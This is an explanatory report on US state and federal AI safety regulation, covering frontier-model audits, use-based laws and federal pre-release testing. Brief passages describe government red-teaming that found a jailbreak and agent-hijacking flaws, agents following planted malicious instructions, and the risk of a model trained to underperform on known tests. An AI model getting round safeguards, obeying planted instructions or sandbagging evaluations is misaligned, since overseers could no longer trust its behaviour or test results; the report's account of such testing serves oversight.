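State Representative Daniel Didech first proposed audits in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill that also dealt with child safety and chatbots. SB 315, which he sponsored in the House, covers only frontier models. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with Republicans casting all five votes against it.

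TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, also opposed the Illinois bill, as did the trade group NetChoice. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes OpenAI's position as a "sudden change of heart". The company had come to favour a series of matching state laws as a route to a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". Anthropic's head of state relations, Cesar Fernandez, said the law would help set a baseline for every leading developer.

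Both companies had commercial reasons to take this view. They had already done much of the preparation by publishing frameworks, and similar laws in several states cost less to follow than conflicting ones. Their support also made it harder for the trade groups to argue that an audit would be unworkable for frontier developers.

### The bills in Michigan and Massachusetts

Audits have had Republican support elsewhere. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) in the Michigan Legislature on 24 June 2025, before California's committee added its audit clause. The bill would require companies to have safety protocols, report quarterly on how they apply them, and have an outside auditor confirm that they do. It would cover companies that spend more than $100 million a year on foundation models or $5 million on a single one, according to MIRS News' *What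 Guardrails Are Needed For AI*.

The bill had support from both parties, but the Mackinac Center's *AI bills in Michigan House follow heavy handed and punitive regulatory approach* predicted that it and a companion bill on AI crimes would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. A committee approved HB 4668 on 11 September 2025, and the House sent it to committee again a week later. LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session* listed no further action as of June 2026.

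Massachusetts may go further than Illinois. Senator Barry Finegold's bill on frontier models, S. 2630, went to the Senate's Ways and Means Committee in October 2025. AI provisions that he sponsored then passed the Senate on 24 July 2026 as part of a large economic development bill. An amendment to that bill, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), includes an annual compliance audit that closely follows the Illinois wording, and adds a separate evaluation of the models themselves.

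| | Illinois audit | Proposed Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Whether the company followed its framework and the disclosure rules | How great each catastrophic risk is, given the model's abilities and safeguards |
| How often | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Necessary materials, including unredacted documents | The same, plus the developer's most capable models |
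| Who publishes the report | The developer | The evaluator, with a link from the developer |
| Earliest start | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

The Massachusetts evaluator would also have to state whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate, and to consider how far the models could automate AI research. The amendment gives the evaluator no power to stop a release, but a company would find it harder to release a model quietly if the evaluator was about to publish a warning.

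Anthropic supports this proposal, while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. In August, OpenAI told legislators that they should consider a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, and warned against "fragmented oversight". Its objection is partly about consistency between states, but the rule it prefers also wouldn't require outsiders to judge its models.

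The House passed its version of the economic development bill without any provisions on frontier AI, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to agree on a single text since 30 July. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that they had not done so by early December. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass a final version by the end of the session on 5 January 2027.

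### Too few auditors

CCIA argued that Illinois had no infrastructure, standards or qualified evaluators for the audits it was requiring. It wanted the state to study first whether independent verification was feasible, as Virginia and Connecticut had told their agencies to do. Illinois gave auditors about 18 months from the governor's signature to prepare, while California's abandoned clause would have given them more than four years.

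Supporters reply that the requirement will create a supply of AI auditors, because firms have little reason to train auditors until someone has to hire them. Didech pointed to "a developing robust ecosystem" that included large international accounting firms. The law firm Cooley notes that the European Union already requires independent audits of very large online platforms. Firms therefore have some experience auditing how technology companies manage risk.

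Akerman expects the Illinois law to cover perhaps a dozen companies, which means about a dozen audits a year. The number could be even lower, since the models that Epoch AI's public count placed above the compute threshold came from only two companies, xAI and OpenAI. For a dozen companies, Massachusetts would require 12 outside audits and at least 36 outside evaluations a year, and the evaluations need people who can test a model for biological or cyber risks.

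A shortage of standards is a more serious problem for Illinois than a shortage of staff. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no widely recognized certification or licence exists for auditing AI safety. TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company "substantially complied" with a loosely worded promise, so the complaint is fair there, but it overstates the difficulty of checking whether a company ran a test on a given date.

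### Cost and confidential access

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under SB 315, so the cost is unknown. It is unlikely to threaten a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but it could weaken the law if a thorough audit costs more than the penalty for skipping the first one, which is at most $1 million. The risk to the company's reputation and the higher penalties for later violations would then have to provide the rest of the deterrent.

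Audits also create legal risk for companies. Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators by showing them where practice departed from policy, and that its findings could be used as evidence in lawsuits. Supporters of verification would count this as a benefit. But the risk also gives companies a reason to write less down, and auditors rely on written records.

The Chamber of Progress objected that the law would "expose sensitive systems to untested auditors". A leak of security details or test results on biological weapons could do harm. The act lets developers control how auditors see such material, and an auditor checking compliance can usually work from documents without handling the model's weights. The greater danger may be that developers use this control to hinder audits, because Illinois, unlike the Massachusetts amendment, does not expressly require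 their security rules to be reasonable. A company could make the work slow and awkward by banning notes, though it would still have to provide the access the auditor needs, and the report must describe what information the auditor reviewed.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under SB 315 the developer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor that hopes to keep the client has a reason to be lenient, even though the fee for any one audit can't depend on its result. A specialist firm has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one could hurt it badly.

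The ban on financial interests will stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is less clear whether the ban covers a firm that earns much more from the developer for other services than for the audit. Illinois does not license auditors or make companies change them periodically. It relies mainly on disclosure. The report must name the people involved, list their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

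The Massachusetts amendment has stricter rules. An auditor or evaluator could not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management. Before starting, it would have to certify its independence to the attorney general and disclose its funding and other recent work for the company. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, and could publish ratings of their work. The state could also arrange pooled funding, which would make an evaluator's income depend less on any one client. Until such funding existed, developers could still pay evaluators directly at market rates.

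## Colorado, Texas and other states that regulate how AI is used

California, New York and Illinois regulate companies based on the size of the models they train. Colorado, Texas, Utah and Connecticut mainly regulate what people do with AI, whatever model they use. Their laws cover uses such as ranking job applicants and talking to children, and many of these systems are far too small to count as frontier models.

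### The case for regulating uses

People who favour this approach point to the harm that AI can do today. Screening software can reject a qualified applicant, a lender's model can overcharge a borrower, and a chatbot can encourage a teenager's thoughts of suicide. A model can do these things without being capable of helping someone build a weapon. According to a bill analysis from the Texas Legislature, witnesses told legislators that unchecked systems may "inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions".

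A threshold based on training compute would miss most of these systems. A program that scores loan applications may need only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations to train and still affect thousands of people a week. A frontier model can draft a birthday card or rank job candidates, but only the second use can deprive someone of a living. The employer chooses that use, knows whom it rejected and can change the process. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's latest law as shifting focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

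Legislators can also build on existing laws against discrimination and deception, which long predate AI. A court can examine what happened to a particular applicant, which is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

It is plausible that ordinary AI systems cause most of today's harm, but this is hard to measure, partly because people who lose a job or are denied a loan may never learn that software was involved. Most of these laws therefore require companies to tell them when it was.

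### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado passed the broadest of these laws. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that make or substantially contribute to a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether to hire them. It required developers and "deployers", the businesses that use these systems, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using an AI system.

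The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers to give deployers the information they needed to assess a system's impact, and to publish a summary of how they managed the risk of discrimination. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year for discrimination. According to HR Dive, they also had to repeat the impact assessment annually and within 90 days of any modification. Developers and deployers both had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination.

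Companies that took the specified steps were presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. The act did not name a particular test, but a deployer could hardly have done the yearly review properly without comparing results for different groups, so the review requirement was close to a duty to test for bias.

### How Colorado delayed and replaced it

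Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. They could not agree on the changes. In a 2025 special session they only moved the start date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A working group that included legislators and officials from the governor's and attorney general's offices then tried to resolve the disagreement. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

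The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeals the 2024 act's provisions only from that date, so the 2024 duties formally appear to have applied since 30 June. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, however, describes the 2024 act as scrapped before it could take effect.

In practice, nobody is enforcing them. Only the attorney general, Phil Weiser, can do so, and he confirmed after a federal lawsuit against the act that he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*.

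### What Colorado will require from January 2027

SB 26-189 covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the result, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act drops the duties closest to testing:

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
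|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Assessment | Impact assessments and a yearly review | None |
| Developer's duty to deployers | Information for impact assessments | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits and risks, instructions for use |
| Notice to the person | Before and after the decision | Before the decision, and within 30 days after an adverse one |
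| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |

The human reviewer must have training, access to the underlying evidence and the authority to change the decision, and may not simply default to the system's output.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation that seems fixable, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need less than half of one extra employee, which suggests there will be few investigations.

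The advocacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue and that many of the industries most likely to use such systems are exempt. For example, the act lists health care as a covered field but exempts most decisions by organizations subject to the federal health privacy law, though not decisions about their own staff.

Businesses complain about the timetable. The attorney general's office kept the January start in its October draft of the detailed rules, but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise does not bind future enforcement, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

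### Texas: a ban on harmful intentions

Texas considered something closer to Colorado's first law. An early draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* by State Representative Giovanni Capriglione defined "algorithmic discrimination", a term missing from the final version. The act that took effect on 1 January 2026, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, instead prohibits a short list of purposes. No one may develop or deploy an AI system:

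- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group
- with the sole intent of violating people's constitutional rights.

The act also bans systems made solely to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. Government bodies may not use AI to give people social scores, and must tell members of the public when they are dealing with an AI system.

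Because the discrimination clause requires intent, it does not cover a company whose system perpetuates bias inadvertently, even though the bill analysis had warned about such systems. A "disparate impact", meaning worse results for one group whether or not anybody wanted them, is not enough by itself to prove an intent to discriminate.

Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

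Texas does not require companies to test their systems, but it protects some that do. A company is not liable if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming. It has the same protection if it finds the violation through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On the most natural reading, following the framework is not a defence on its own, because the company must also have found the violation.

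This partly answers a worry lawyers raised about the Illinois audits, that a company's own records could become evidence against it. But the defence fits awkwardly in a law about intentions, because a company seldom needs a red team to find out what it intended. The protection would matter more if a few employees had misused a system without their managers' knowledge.

The act also creates a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try out products on the market while the state waives certain rules. A company must describe its system, assess the effects on consumers and public safety, and plan for anything that goes wrong. The company can then operate for up to 36 months, with quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback. The state cannot waive the act's own prohibitions. Participants do not have to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities.

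### Utah and Connecticut

Utah's rules are mostly about disclosure. A 2024 law required businesses to tell consumers about certain uses of generative AI, and two bills narrowed it the next year (Gluck, *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). Businesses now have to disclose generative AI use only when a consumer asks or in high-risk interactions such as medical, legal or financial advice, according to BABL AI's *Utah’s Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, updated February 2026). The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* protects a company from enforcement of the disclosure requirement if its system clearly identifies itself as AI at the start of an interaction and throughout. A separate law covers mental health chatbots.

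Utah also has a sandbox, the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory, which uses regulatory agreements with participants. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) revised the sandbox's terms. The disclosure law will expire on 1 July 2027 unless legislators extend it again.

Connecticut's Senate passed an earlier bill that would have made companies disclose their use of AI, but the House dropped it after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?*. The legislature passed a different package, SB 5, on 1 May 2026, and Lamont announced on 2 June that he had signed it, according to his office's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026).

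Connecticut's hiring rules require disclosure but no risk assessments, and will apply to systems deployed from 1 October 2027, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* explains that operators of AI companions must also have procedures to detect and respond to users who talk of harming themselves. Colorado passed similar rules for chatbots in 2026. Connecticut's act regulates some model developers as well as how AI is used, because it protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026).

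### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a large developer sells access to a frontier model. A small vendor uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a retailer uses the tool in Denver and Dallas. In spring 2027, 500 men and 500 women with similar qualifications apply. The tool recommends 100 of the men (20 percent) and 60 of the women (12 percent).

Neither state's AI act requires anyone to calculate those two percentages. Colorado's 2024 act would have come close, because the retailer's yearly review should have exposed the gap. Under the act that replaced it, the vendor must tell the retailer about the tool's known risks, including any bias the vendor has found through testing. A vendor that has never tested for bias may have nothing to disclose.

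The retailer must tell the Denver applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days, explain the tool's role to those it rejects. A rejected woman can ask for a human review and correct a wrong date in her employment history, though she cannot demand a correction to her score. These rights may help her, but she would not learn from the retailer's letter that the tool recommended only 12 percent of women.

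In Colorado, the pressure to test comes from liability. Applicants can still sue under the state's discrimination law, and a court would divide the fault between the retailer and the vendor. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Both therefore have good reason to test the tool before an applicant sues.

The frontier developer probably has no duties under Colorado's act if it did not market its model for such decisions and does not know that the vendor built the model into the tool. The attorney general's August draft would extend obligations to "midstream developers", according to the law blog Byte Back (2026), a term that seems to fit a vendor building on someone else's model.

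In Dallas, the vendor and the retailer would break the Texas act only if they intended to discriminate, and the gap alone would not prove that intent. After receiving a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand that a company disclose the measures it uses to evaluate its system. But the act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, so a rejected applicant may not be able to start that process. She might still have a claim under federal employment law.

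SB 53 would not help her either, because a biased ranking falls far outside its definition of catastrophic risk and neither the vendor nor the retailer is a frontier developer.

California regulates automated hiring separately, under privacy rules whose requirements for automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that these rules cover larger businesses whose software makes decisions without meaningful human involvement. These businesses must normally let people opt out or appeal to a human, unless the software is a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination. This exemption gives employers a reason to test for bias.

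### Models that are dangerous before anyone deploys them

Rules about how AI is used have little effect until somebody uses the system, and a frontier model can be dangerous before then. Thieves could steal its weights, or its developer could lose control of it during internal work. Texas bars civil penalties for a system that nobody has deployed, and Colorado exempts systems that a developer builds and keeps for internal purposes. Anthropic knew of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities before it announced the model, but neither state's law would have required the company to test the model or to restrict it afterwards.

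A criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid is already breaking the law, and another prohibition is unlikely to deter them. The developer could make the attack harder by adding safeguards, but under the Texas act it is not liable when another person uses its system in a prohibited way.

Supporters of use-based law can reply that it was never meant to prevent such attacks, and that a state can regulate both models and uses, as California does. This is a good reason to have laws like Colorado's, since SB 53 regulates models and would not protect the retailer's applicants, but it does not justify relying on use-based laws alone. A 60-day period to correct a violation makes sense when an employer has forgotten to send a notice, but it would be useless after an attack on the grid.

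## The White House and the Commerce Department: voluntary tests and case-by-case intervention

The federal executive branch has focused on models that could do serious harm before anyone deploys them, a danger that use-based laws miss. It has no statute like California's. The Commerce Department tests models that companies agree to share, and the White House collects promises from the largest developers. In the summer of 2026, the government held back one company's models by order and another's by request.

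### The administration's case

President Trump's argument starts with competition from China. A government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, describes a race in which whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". If American developers had to wait months for approval and Chinese developers did not, other countries might come to rely on Chinese models, and China's armed forces might get the better tools. The United States would then have less say over the technology, which would be no safer.

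The administration also believes that America leads in AI partly because, as Trump's June 2026 order puts it, "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). It objects to state laws as well. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the president's December 2025 order was meant to protect companies from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

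The other argument is national security. To judge whether a model could help a foreign government break into a power grid, testers need to know which weaknesses that government already exploits and which defences would stop it. Much of that knowledge is classified, available to the National Security Agency (NSA) but usually not to a state attorney general or a private auditor in Illinois. A published test could also show attackers what to try. A company may share an unfinished model more readily with an agency that wants to fix weaknesses than with one that can fine it.

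The security argument is stronger than the race argument, which has some force against a rule that makes developers wait for permission but much less against a disclosure law such as SB 53.

### How CAISI tests models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, does the civilian testing. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Around the same time, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

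CAISI can't require companies to submit their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first in August 2024, agreeing to collaborate on "AI safety research, testing, and evaluation", according to Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models so that CAISI could assess the models' capabilities and security before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

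Some of the tests measure what a model can do. In December 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which covered hacking, biology and software development. The American testers gave o1 a set of 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 45 percent of them, while the best earlier model tested solved 35 percent.

In other tests, evaluators try to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given CAISI and the British institute several versions of its systems, ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. They found a jailbreak serious enough that Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. That month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent,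 a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

These cases show voluntary testing at its best. The companies gave outsiders more access than any state law requires, and they fixed the faults quickly. But they also chose what to share and what to tell the public afterwards.

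CAISI can draw on other agencies to test for risks that require classified knowledge to assess. In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group, with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department's laboratories can judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, which a software tester cannot do. NIST again announced a multi-agency task force in May 2026, and *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* called the plan to test models before release a sharp reversal of the White House's hands-off policy.

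CAISI used to publish some of its results. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. It later stopped publishing such reports, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

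The same article describes CAISI as short of money and stable leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

White House officials have taken more control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. ABC News found in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the agency influence and money. CAISI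 no longer publishes its reports, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell which is happening.

### Mythos and the argument over a review system

Anthropic's Mythos Preview changed the administration's policy. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, 15 months after Trump set out on his first day to free AI from government constraints. Anthropic had restricted the model voluntarily, but another company might not be as cautious. OpenAI soon had a model with similar hacking abilities.

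The most pressing problem was time. A developer may know what its model can do weeks or months before hospitals, small businesses and local governments have a chance to prepare. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, set out how the government could use that interval without forcing anyone to take part:

1. The developer gives CAISI the model two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI tests it. If the model would expose important systems to attack, CAISI tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks.
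3. CISA's director decides whether a "significant incident" is likely to occur imminently. That finding would unlock emergency powers and a fund for finding and repairing weaknesses.

Companies would have reason to agree, because a developer that skipped federal tests would take the blame for any attack that followed. Ball and Frazier imagine a company releasing a model that is good at hacking days before an election. The losing side could claim that someone had used it to tamper with the vote, and the company would struggle to disprove the claim.

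Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could make the tests compulsory. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used, lets the government put its own defence orders first, pay for the production of critical goods and gather information from industry. They argued that Congress meant the information-gathering power for purposes such as finding weak points in supply chains, and that compelling a company to hand over a model did not clearly fall within that power. They dismissed two other statutes, on economic emergencies and on communications, more briefly. They did not discuss export controls, which the administration used five weeks later.

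The administration was divided. CAISI announced its new agreements in May but soon had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on an executive order, a person familiar with the matter told Axios's newsletter *AI+ Government*. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). For several days, observers believed that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, and Elon Musk had successfully lobbied to kill the order, according to the commentary *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June.

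### What the June order set up

Much of Executive Order 14409 concerns the defence of government networks. The section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to create two things.

The first was a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", which the NSA's director uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". This threshold depends on what a model can do rather than on its training compute, so it could catch an efficient model that the state laws don't cover. But developers can't look up a classified threshold as they can one written in a statute. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would not qualify.

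The second was a voluntary framework for sharing models. A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from release to "other trusted partners", though several accounts say public release, so the government could have a model more than 30 days before the public. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, 61 days before the public.

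The order does not mention CAISI, the body with the most experience testing frontier models for the government, so CAISI has no guaranteed part in the new system. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) lists NIST among the bodies involved, but the order gives NIST's director only a consulting role, and the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work.

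Section 3(c) addresses the fear of licensing by saying that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a promise never to block a model, because it limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also says that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue if officials broke the assurance.

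### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department used one of those other powers ten days later. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It was in the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 12 June the department applied export controls to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version with more restricted access, and Anthropic withdrew both. Both were available again on 1 July, 19 days later.

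*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented and a "stark contradiction" of the June order. The second claim goes too far legally, because the disclaimer did not cover export controls, but it is a fair description of the policy. A company reading the order on 2 June would not have expected the government to remove a newly released model that month.

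Anthropic's relations with the government were already bad. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that Anthropic had resisted Pentagon demands to loosen safeguards on military uses of its models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk", which led to several lawsuits. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The models' hacking abilities were real. But because of the earlier quarrel and the lack of published criteria, outsiders can't easily rule out mixed motives.

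### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its regulations define an export as, among other things, "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". Sending a copy of a model's weights to a company in France would qualify. Anthropic's ordinary customers never receive the weights. They send text to a server and get text back.

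The department's past advice supports the view that this is not an export. In 2009 it told a company that supplying computing power to foreign customers over the internet was not in itself subject to the export rules, because the supplier sent them no goods, software or technology. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because its supporters thought existing law did not fully cover it.

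The government could reply that a model's answer can itself contain something controlled. The export rules already restrict certain hacking tools, so if a model gives working attack code to a user in another country, the answer might be an illegal export. The government could also point to the 2018 act, which lets the department restrict some help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, even if no product crosses a border.

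Neither reply easily justifies withdrawing a general-purpose model from everyone. The first would support banning certain answers, and the second requires a link to a particular kind of user or use. For example, a customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to tidy a spreadsheet receives nothing the rules control.

An export rule could cut off Americans because the regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export, even if it happens inside the United States. If the department applied that principle to a chatbot, the developer would have to check every user's nationality or switch the model off. With millions of users, switching it off is the only quick way to comply.

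A developer would find this hard to argue in court. The 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review, in which a judge asks whether an agency acted reasonably and followed proper procedure. The company would have to show that the department had exceeded its powers under the act or violated the Constitution, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Such a case could easily take longer than the 19 days the restriction lasted.

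### Free speech and due process

The First Amendment objection is that the government normally may not require people to get permission before they publish. Courts have applied this to software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court found that export licensing of encryption code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because officials had no firm deadline and applicants had no right to prompt judicial review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

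An AI model is a harder case than source code, which programmers read, because nobody reads a frontier model's weights to learn its developer's opinions. The government could argue that it was restricting what the model does, such as breaking into computers, and not any message. Courts allow more regulation of that kind. Users also have an interest, since many rely on these models to write and find information. A rule against producing attack code would probably survive a challenge. Withdrawing a model completely is more vulnerable, because it also stops a great deal of harmless expression. The objection would be much stronger if officials made release depend on a model's political answers, which the Center for American Progress worries about.

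Due process concerns how the government reached its decision. The Fifth Amendment requires a fair procedure before the government takes someone's property, though officials can act first in an emergency and hold the hearing later. The closest precedent is *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, without telling it why. A federal appeals court ruled that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and to answer it, even though the order concerned national security.

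A developer in Anthropic's position could likewise reasonably demand to know which test result had alarmed the government and what change would satisfy it. This might not make the model available again any sooner, because a court following *Ralls* could leave the restriction in place while the company prepared its answer.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two weeks after the directive, the government got a similar result with a request to OpenAI. The company had planned to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At their request, it began with a "limited preview" for a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. According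 to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic forced to withdraw its models. Consulting the government first delayed OpenAI's launch by 12 days, from 26 June to 8 July, while Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19. If a day of delay and a day of withdrawal did equal harm, a company would do better to consult only when it put the chance of a forced withdrawal above 12 in 19, or about 63 percent. But withdrawing a product is worse than launching it late, because customers have already built their work around it. If a day of withdrawal did three times as much harm, a figure invented for illustration, consulting would be the better choice once the chance passed about 21 percent. This rough calculation shows how a government that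 rarely intervenes could still get most developers to consult it.

The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June was ready in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies discussed it at the White House on 4 August. The administration did not publish it, which annoyed smaller developers. Several senators wrote to ask for details. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

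Keeping the NSA's hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on tests it had seen. That doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, since officials could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can contest it without revealing any test questions. The secrecy also favours the companies that took part in the discussions. A small developer can ask officials whether its model is covered, but it can't predict the answer and so can't plan for it.

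### The September accord and the SI Force

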